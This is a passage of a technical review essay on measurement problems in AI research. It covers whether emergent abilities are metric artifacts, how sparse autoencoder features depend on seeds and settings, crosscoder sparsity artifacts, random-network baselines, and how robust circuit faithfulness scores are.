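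Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They used 12 benchmarks to test copies of each model saved throughout training. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were the exam-question sets MMLU and C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of grade-school math problems.

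To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score is harder to interpret, because it did improve before the loss reached 2.2. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores

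(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

Because neither model uses any information about the questions, an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that a model has stopped favoring certain letters. Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability, and by that standard, ability still appears only past a threshold. They make the same argument about Schaeffer's LaMDA results. If Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

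This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain everything, but scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping. Du and colleagues tried the continuous metrics only on multiple-choice tests. The math problems showed the same threshold under exact match, where one wrong step can ruin the answer, so Schaeffer's explanation might still apply there. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so developers can't assume the same threshold for another family of models.

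### Objections to Schaeffer's graphs

Berti and colleagues argue that Schaeffer's graphs don't show what the paper claims. The graph of accuracy with extra test questions uses a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. On an ordinary axis, the largest model would still be far ahead of the others. Berti and colleagues are right about this, but the logarithmic axis is useful for showing whether small models are improving from a very low level. In Ganguli's results, accuracy rose eightfold between 6 and 13 billion weights and tenfold between 13 and 175 billion. The first rise is nearly invisible on an ordinary axis.

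They also question token edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 needs only one correction even though it is off by 7,000. This makes edit distance a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but it was still a reasonable way for Schaeffer to test whether the outputs changed gradually.

Two of the survey's other objections are weaker. The first is that French-to-English translation improves suddenly even under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit by comparing short sequences of words. But simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that BLEU itself falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. In the second, Berti and colleagues criticize Schaeffer's team for calling an ability emergent only if a measure of abruptness exceeds 100. The main text of the mirage paper doesn't mention this cutoff, and its 92% figure comes from hand-labeled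 examples.

The survey describes further evidence on both sides. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But their sample combined models with many designs and training methods, and averaging over them could smooth out jumps that happen at different model sizes. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary training text. The models' learning of the facts in them changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the text, even when the researchers measured it by loss.

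### Two clusters of outcomes

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded at the 40-digit sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

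A graph with one training run per network size can show a jump that is due to chance. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, and a researcher trains one network at each size. In 49% of such comparisons, the smaller network fails and the larger one succeeds, so the ability seems to emerge between them. In 9%, it seems to disappear. Using the same seed number at both sizes doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that gave a nearly straight line and another that gave a sudden jump, with the same data and settings.

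Averaging over seeds gives a smoother curve, but the curve may not match any of the runs. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so the clusters are not an artifact of exact match. They also found signs of a real threshold. Single-layer networks never generalized to longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had enough layers, at smaller sizes than those at which most runs succeeded.

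Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for language the team took existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced part of the final layers with random weights, and trained each model further on web text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because it didn't answer in the right format. The other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. All 80 versions of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored at about the guessing level or above. In the smaller model, the loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, but the overall training loss did not.

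The two groups here differ mostly in whether the model learned to give a valid answer, so this comparison provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning. It is also unclear how strongly full-scale training depends on the seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, though a few runs differed substantially.

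### Smooth, predictable and relevant

People in this debate often treat three questions as one: whether the performance curve is smooth, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the metric that jumps is the one that matters in practice.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside networks. Much of this evidence comes from changes during a single training run, such as grokking, while the original claim was about model size. A smooth metric can also mislead, since the average loss over many kinds of text may fall steadily while the model learns one skill abruptly. Claims that misalignment sets in suddenly during fine-tuning also raise the question of whether the metric makes the change look sudden.

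A sharp curve can be predictable. In the ten-token example, anyone could forecast the steep rise in exact match by measuring p in small models and extrapolating. Wei and colleagues, however, couldn't predict at what size the ordinary scores on their six tasks would start to rise, even though loss improved smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe a forecasting method from Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a task to make the ability appear earlier. Snell's team could predict from how much earlier it appeared whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

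A factor of four gives little warning, however. The PaLM model that passed the test of word meaning used roughly ten times as much compute as the next smaller one. Barez and colleagues consider forecasts of safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped, because in most studies researchers identify the early signs only after they know the outcome.

Which metric matters depends on how people use the model. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, exact match is the right measure. A rise in accuracy from 0.1% to 60% then matters to users, even if the model's reliability on each step improved gradually. Edit distance would make that rise easier to forecast.

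For some dangerous tasks, even exact match on a single attempt understates the risk, because an attacker who can check the results may try many times. At a success rate of one in 1,024, a thousand independent attempts have a 62% chance of at least one success, even though a 100-item test would usually give a score of zero. Researchers have made some progress on estimating such rare events. Barez and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to forecast the risk of harmful outputs across up to a thousand times as many queries.

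## Do sparse autoencoders find features of the model or of their own settings?

Grokking shows that test scores can miss changes inside a network, so many safety researchers want to look at the internals directly. They start from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in each list, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover these directions, which they call features. If SAEs work as hoped, researchers could list what a model represents and check the list for signs of deception, for example. But if the list depends mainly on the SAE's settings, it is poor evidence about the model.

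### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE converts an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) determines when each feature is active, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction of one feature. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the classic version, training minimizes

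loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with only a few. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful, but researchers hope that the sparsest description will use the model's own concepts.

Several choices shape the result:

- Size. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several more specific ones. In the extreme case, as Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out, every example could have its own entry.
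- Sparsity. A higher λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.
- Activation rule. The classic SAE uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, together with the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK does this across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.
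- Seed. Different starting weights can lead to a different dictionary.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same text in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. Because an SAE's features come in arbitrary order, an algorithm matched the two sets one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest overall cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

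Only 42% of features met this standard. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features seem interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on short strings inside longer words. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some features that people would find meaningful.

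The overlap also depended on the other settings. It fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. This fits an earlier finding by Braun and colleagues that standard L1 SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's final output, instead of the activations, the features differed a lot between seeds. Adding a loss term for the activations in later layers made the features similar across seeds again.

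Using the same random seed can also create spurious agreement between SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and reported good matches between features in neighboring layers. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that.

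### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more optimistic view of seed dependence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary they estimated

p = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves a sizable 38% in between. The average p was about 0.75, far above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Part of the gap may come from the definition, since Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, but the models and dictionary sizes differed too.

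The team then removed features and measured the effect. Unstable features are active less often and more weakly, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable features still hurt the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

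So one dictionary may capture most of what matters for predicting ordinary text. This is less reassuring for safety, because removing a feature that matters only in rare situations would do little damage on average.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some features are unstable. On a flat sheet of paper, any two perpendicular arrows are enough to describe every position, and no pair is more correct than the same pair rotated. If several of a model's concepts lie in such a plane, different SAEs may learn different sets of arrows for the same plane. The researchers tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Nearly every SAE recovered the 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions. Another 20 lay in a shared plane, and a given SAE feature for these reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

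In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned roughly 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space, and the stable ones 80%. A region that large would cover much of any set of directions, so its size alone is weak evidence. The better evidence is that the main directions from one run described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

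Their comparison of activation rules shows what greater stability costs:

| Activation rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper decline on an even smaller Pythia model. About 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and only 3% with k = 256. But at k = 256, only 21% of the features were active often enough to analyze, and 16% of those were stable. Activations at that layer have only 512 dimensions, so describing them with 256 features is hardly sparse. The collapse probably reflects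 an unreasonable setting more than a general property of SAEs.

The same team estimated stability without training a second SAE. Using six statistics from one run, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction lies to its nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbors were more stable, the opposite of what the team had expected.

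Even a good match doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they can point the same way and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models. Li removed one feature and recorded the change δ₁ in the model's output, then did the same with its match from another seed to get δ₂. A pair passed if

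Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

which means that the two changes differed by at most half the size of the original one. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random directions. Training clearly produces something reproducible, but researchers can't assume that an edit they make with one dictionary will have the same effect with another.

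### A penalty that made shared features look new

Training more SAEs from different seeds won't expose a flaw in the loss itself.

The best example involves crosscoders, a kind of SAE for comparing two models. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) introduced them to study fine-tuning. A crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both models' activations, but each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model. For a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, these are d_base and d_chat. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should have a length of zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sorted features by

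Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value near 1 marks a feature as "chat-only", 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 0 marks it as "base-only". The features fall into three clear groups, which appears to show what fine-tuning adds to a model. That would be valuable to know, since fine-tuning may also introduce unwanted behavior such as deception.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the neat groups were an artifact of the L1 penalty. For a feature with strength f, the penalty is proportional to

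f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways. One, which the team calls complete shrinkage, happens when the base model has the concept but more weakly. In a simplified case where f = 1 and the concept has size b in a model, the crosscoder chooses a length x to minimize

(b − x)² + λx, which gives x = b − λ/2, or zero if that is negative

With λ = 0.6, a concept of size 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.7. If the same concept has size 0.3 in the base model, its length there is zero. Δ is then 1, the same value it would have if the base model lacked the concept.

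The other error, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the chat model and a different feature for the same concept in the base model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same whether they belong to one shared feature or to two separate ones. The team found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

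To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and calculated how much of it would best account for the activations of each model. For a model with activations h(x) on text x, this is the number β that minimizes

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h(x)‖²

Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives a value near 0 for a feature that is truly specific to chat, and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. The team then calculated this ratio separately for two parts of the activations:

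- The error ratio uses the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the concept is in the base model but missing from its reconstruction.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other features already supply the concept.

The team counted a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test. Most chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but when the team compared equal numbers of features from the two crosscoders, more of the BatchTopK features passed at every cutoff they tried.

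BatchTopK helps because its loss has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages duplication, because only a fixed number of features can be active in each batch and splitting a concept in two uses two of those places instead of one.

A causal experiment supports this account. The researchers added chosen features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With L1, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half. But when the researchers ranked the L1 features by the two ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK. Using all features at once closed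 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, but Δ was a bad way to find the features responsible.

A feature whose base direction has zero length therefore isn't necessarily a concept that fine-tuning introduced. Chat-specific features do exist, including one that is active when a user states something false and several related to refusing requests. The main experiments used only the middle layers of small models. Crosscoders also can't show whether fine-tuning created a chat-specific feature or only changed when an existing one is active.

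### How well do partly random SAEs score?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE would do on these tests if it couldn't learn its features freely. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at their random starting values.
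- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE can't learn which patterns should activate each feature.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on three measures. For interpretability, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can detect a concept such as sentiment, they scored 0.69 compared with 0.72. On a test that edits facts by changing features, for example changing the country of Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 compared with 0.72.

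These figures are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the best scores came mainly from the soft-frozen version, whose features can still learn a lot at a similarity of 0.8. A feature can combine 0.8 of its starting vector with 0.6 of any perpendicular vector. The activations here have 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction. A soft-frozen feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction is most useful. The frozen versions, which are closer to a true null baseline, did clearly worse on some tests. With the JumpReLU design, they explained 58–60% of the variance in activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the fully trained one. On fact editing, they scored around 0.6.

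But even the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on sparse probing at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. If so, a high probing score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concept.

Noise in the tests makes small differences hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of SAE tests repeatedly on the same SAE and estimated that two single runs of the one-feature probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds. Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant scored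 best with each seed. Two kinds of score got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

Artificial data tests accuracy more directly. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

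Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Neither does stability across seeds, since an SAE could make the same mistake every time. In real models, TopK features depend more on the seed than those of most other designs, yet TopK was the most accurate design in this experiment, which used artificial features. It isn't clear how far this result carries over to real models, because the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts.

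### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Another baseline is an SAE trained normally on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this baseline with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. For a sample of features, a language model described what activated each one, and the description was scored on how well it predicted where the feature was active.

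In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The smaller models showed a clearer difference. In a separate control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

SAEs may find interpretable features in random networks because these networks still give each word a consistent pattern of activity. An SAE can learn a feature for a given word, and the description "active on this word" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The interpretability score doesn't measure this difference. The researchers say explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

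Stability across seeds distinguishes SAEs trained on a trained model from those trained on a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though the features could still get high interpretability scores. Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, but it can reveal an error that automatic descriptions miss.

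### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for methods other than SAEs. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision, can look just as plausible after someone randomizes the network. Researchers have also found convincing circuits (subsets of components said to carry out a task) in random networks.

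In the original salmon study, the error was simple. The analysis tested a very large number of locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. A standard correction fixes this. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder problem as well, and distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed or the sample of data, or comes from too many uncorrected tests.
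- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researchers measured something other than what they claim, for instance when they take an easily described feature as evidence of learned computation.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems because more data doesn't solve it. If two sets of features describe the same plane equally well, training a thousand more SAEs won't show which set is correct, so the accurate result to report is the plane rather than either set.

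The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like a figure from a survey. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, such as how the output changes when they switch off a component. They would also say what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's true answer, answer predicted by e)

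where D is the chosen measure of error. They would report how uncertain the estimate is, and if several explanations tie for the lowest risk, they would report all of them. They would also repeat the analysis on networks that lack the claimed mechanism. With B such networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Many of these comparisons are cheap, such as shuffling the labels or randomizing one block of layers.

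This would have caught several of the errors described above, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. Researchers could still choose questions that favor their preferred explanation, although readers would at least see the choice. The right comparison also depends on the claim. A feature that tracks one word in a random network correctly describes that network's activity. It becomes a false positive only if someone presents it as a product of learning. The paper calls beating a randomized network a low bar, and exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

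### Can an SAE be useful anyway?

A score that partly random SAEs can match is not good evidence that an SAE has found a model's true features. But an SAE can be useful without finding them. If changing a feature reliably changes the model's behavior in the intended way, the feature is useful for that purpose whether or not another seed would have produced it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs themselves.

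Testing whether SAEs are useful requires comparing them with simpler methods on the same practical task. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs did poorly on such tasks. Outperforming random baselines wouldn't answer that criticism.

Finding a feature that seems to represent deception can give safety researchers a good lead, which they can test by changing the feature and watching what the model does. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because another seed might have produced one, and SAEs may miss features that are rarely active. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible dictionary by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality. This is a sensible way to describe a model's typical behavior, but anyone searching for a rare and dangerous feature would also need to look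 through the discarded ones.

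## Do circuits and measures of similarity survive a change of metric?

A dictionary of features lists what a network may represent, but not how the network uses it. To learn that, researchers look for the circuits that carry out particular tasks. They also compare whole networks to see whether different models represent the world in similar ways. Both kinds of research produce a score, and different reasonable ways of calculating it can give very different results.

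### How researchers test a circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom met for lunch, Tom handed a menu to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, and identified by hand a set of components that seemed to do this.

To test a circuit, researchers usually run the model with everything outside the circuit removed or replaced, which they call ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words:

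faithfulness = 100% × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference in the full model)

A circuit that matches the full model scores 100%. A score below zero means the circuit favors the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

There are several ways to replace a component's output:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero, which destroys all the information in it.
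- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of similar prompts. This removes what varies between prompts, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next.
- Resample ablation uses the output from a different prompt, for example one with other names.

Researchers also choose whether to replace a component's output for every later component (node ablation) or only on one connection to a later component (edge ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

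### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87% using mean ablation on nodes, treating each position in the sentence separately. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating edges gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept positions separate. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Resample ablation did too, although for edges that difference could be due to chance. Some combinations scored below zero. The result above 100% is especially problematic because Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as edges at particular positions, so this test came closest to what they had proposed.

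The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model favors the right name by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit favors it by 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues reversed the order, the scores were substantially higher, and a few prompts scored above 10,000%. They took the wide variation between prompts as a sign that the circuit fails to match the model on many of them.

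*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a more benign explanation for the extreme values. These values usually occurred on prompts where the full model scored the two answers almost equally, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others. This explains the outliers well, but it is less clear whether it explains the ordinary spread in the 2024 results, where the middle half of prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

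Using zero ablation instead of resample ablation changes which components count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained, so the correct circuit was known. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

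Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network and a similar one. The methods used resample ablation, or an approximation of it, but the researchers graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires, which all three recovered perfectly.

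### Do automated methods find the same circuit twice?

Finding circuits by hand is slow. A popular family of automated methods, called edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, averages the estimates over many prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

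overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

The researchers tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three simple language tasks. When they repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase average leaves out one task. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

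Analysis settings could matter more than the sample of prompts. On a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits were about equally good: their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. The same comparison for indirect object identification is less informative because none of the circuits reproduced the behavior well. They had at most 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the full model's on 69–82% of prompts.

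Two very different circuits can both be sufficient for a task because networks often contain redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that removing one pathway may change nothing because others compensate. Each circuit is then evidence that its own edges are enough for the task, but neither is the only mechanism.

Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu and colleagues changed how edge attribution patching weights its gradients, and the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much across samples as before, and often more. But they also found variation that seems to come from the model. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over all the templates may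 therefore mix several mechanisms. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. That is a big conclusion to draw from a few simple tasks in small models, but it is a good reason to test circuits on new phrasings.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the largest sweep so far, covers 15,840 preregistered combinations of analysis settings for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, all taken from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the layers where most of it lies. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and still did 59.4% of the time when the metric was held fixed. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in the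 early layers, and the next most common (28%) a small circuit in the late layers.

The median overlap between circuits was 4%, but this figure exaggerates the problem. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and another third had 5,000 or 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.2% with one of 5,000, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one. Pairs this mismatched in size make up 23% of all pairs. The sample is also lopsided, because more than half of the combinations produced no circuit and a single metric produced 52% of the circuits.

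In a fairer comparison, with circuit size held fixed, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same size. So the methods detect something real about the model, but two competent analysts could still disagree about where in the network the behavior happens.

### Do networks converge on a shared representation?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network learned from images and the other from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked how much of the evidence depends on the similarity measure.

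The experiment uses n pictures with matching texts. A vision model turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same for each text. The two kinds of vector can't be compared directly because they have different lengths and their entries mean different things, so researchers check whether items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this globally. For each model, one makes a table of how similar every item is to every other, using inner products of the vectors after subtracting their average. If the tables are K and L, then

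CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 if the tables match up to scale. A neighborhood measure called mutual nearest neighbors ignores most of the table. For each item, it lists the ten closest items in each model and calculates what share of the two lists is the same, then averages over all items.

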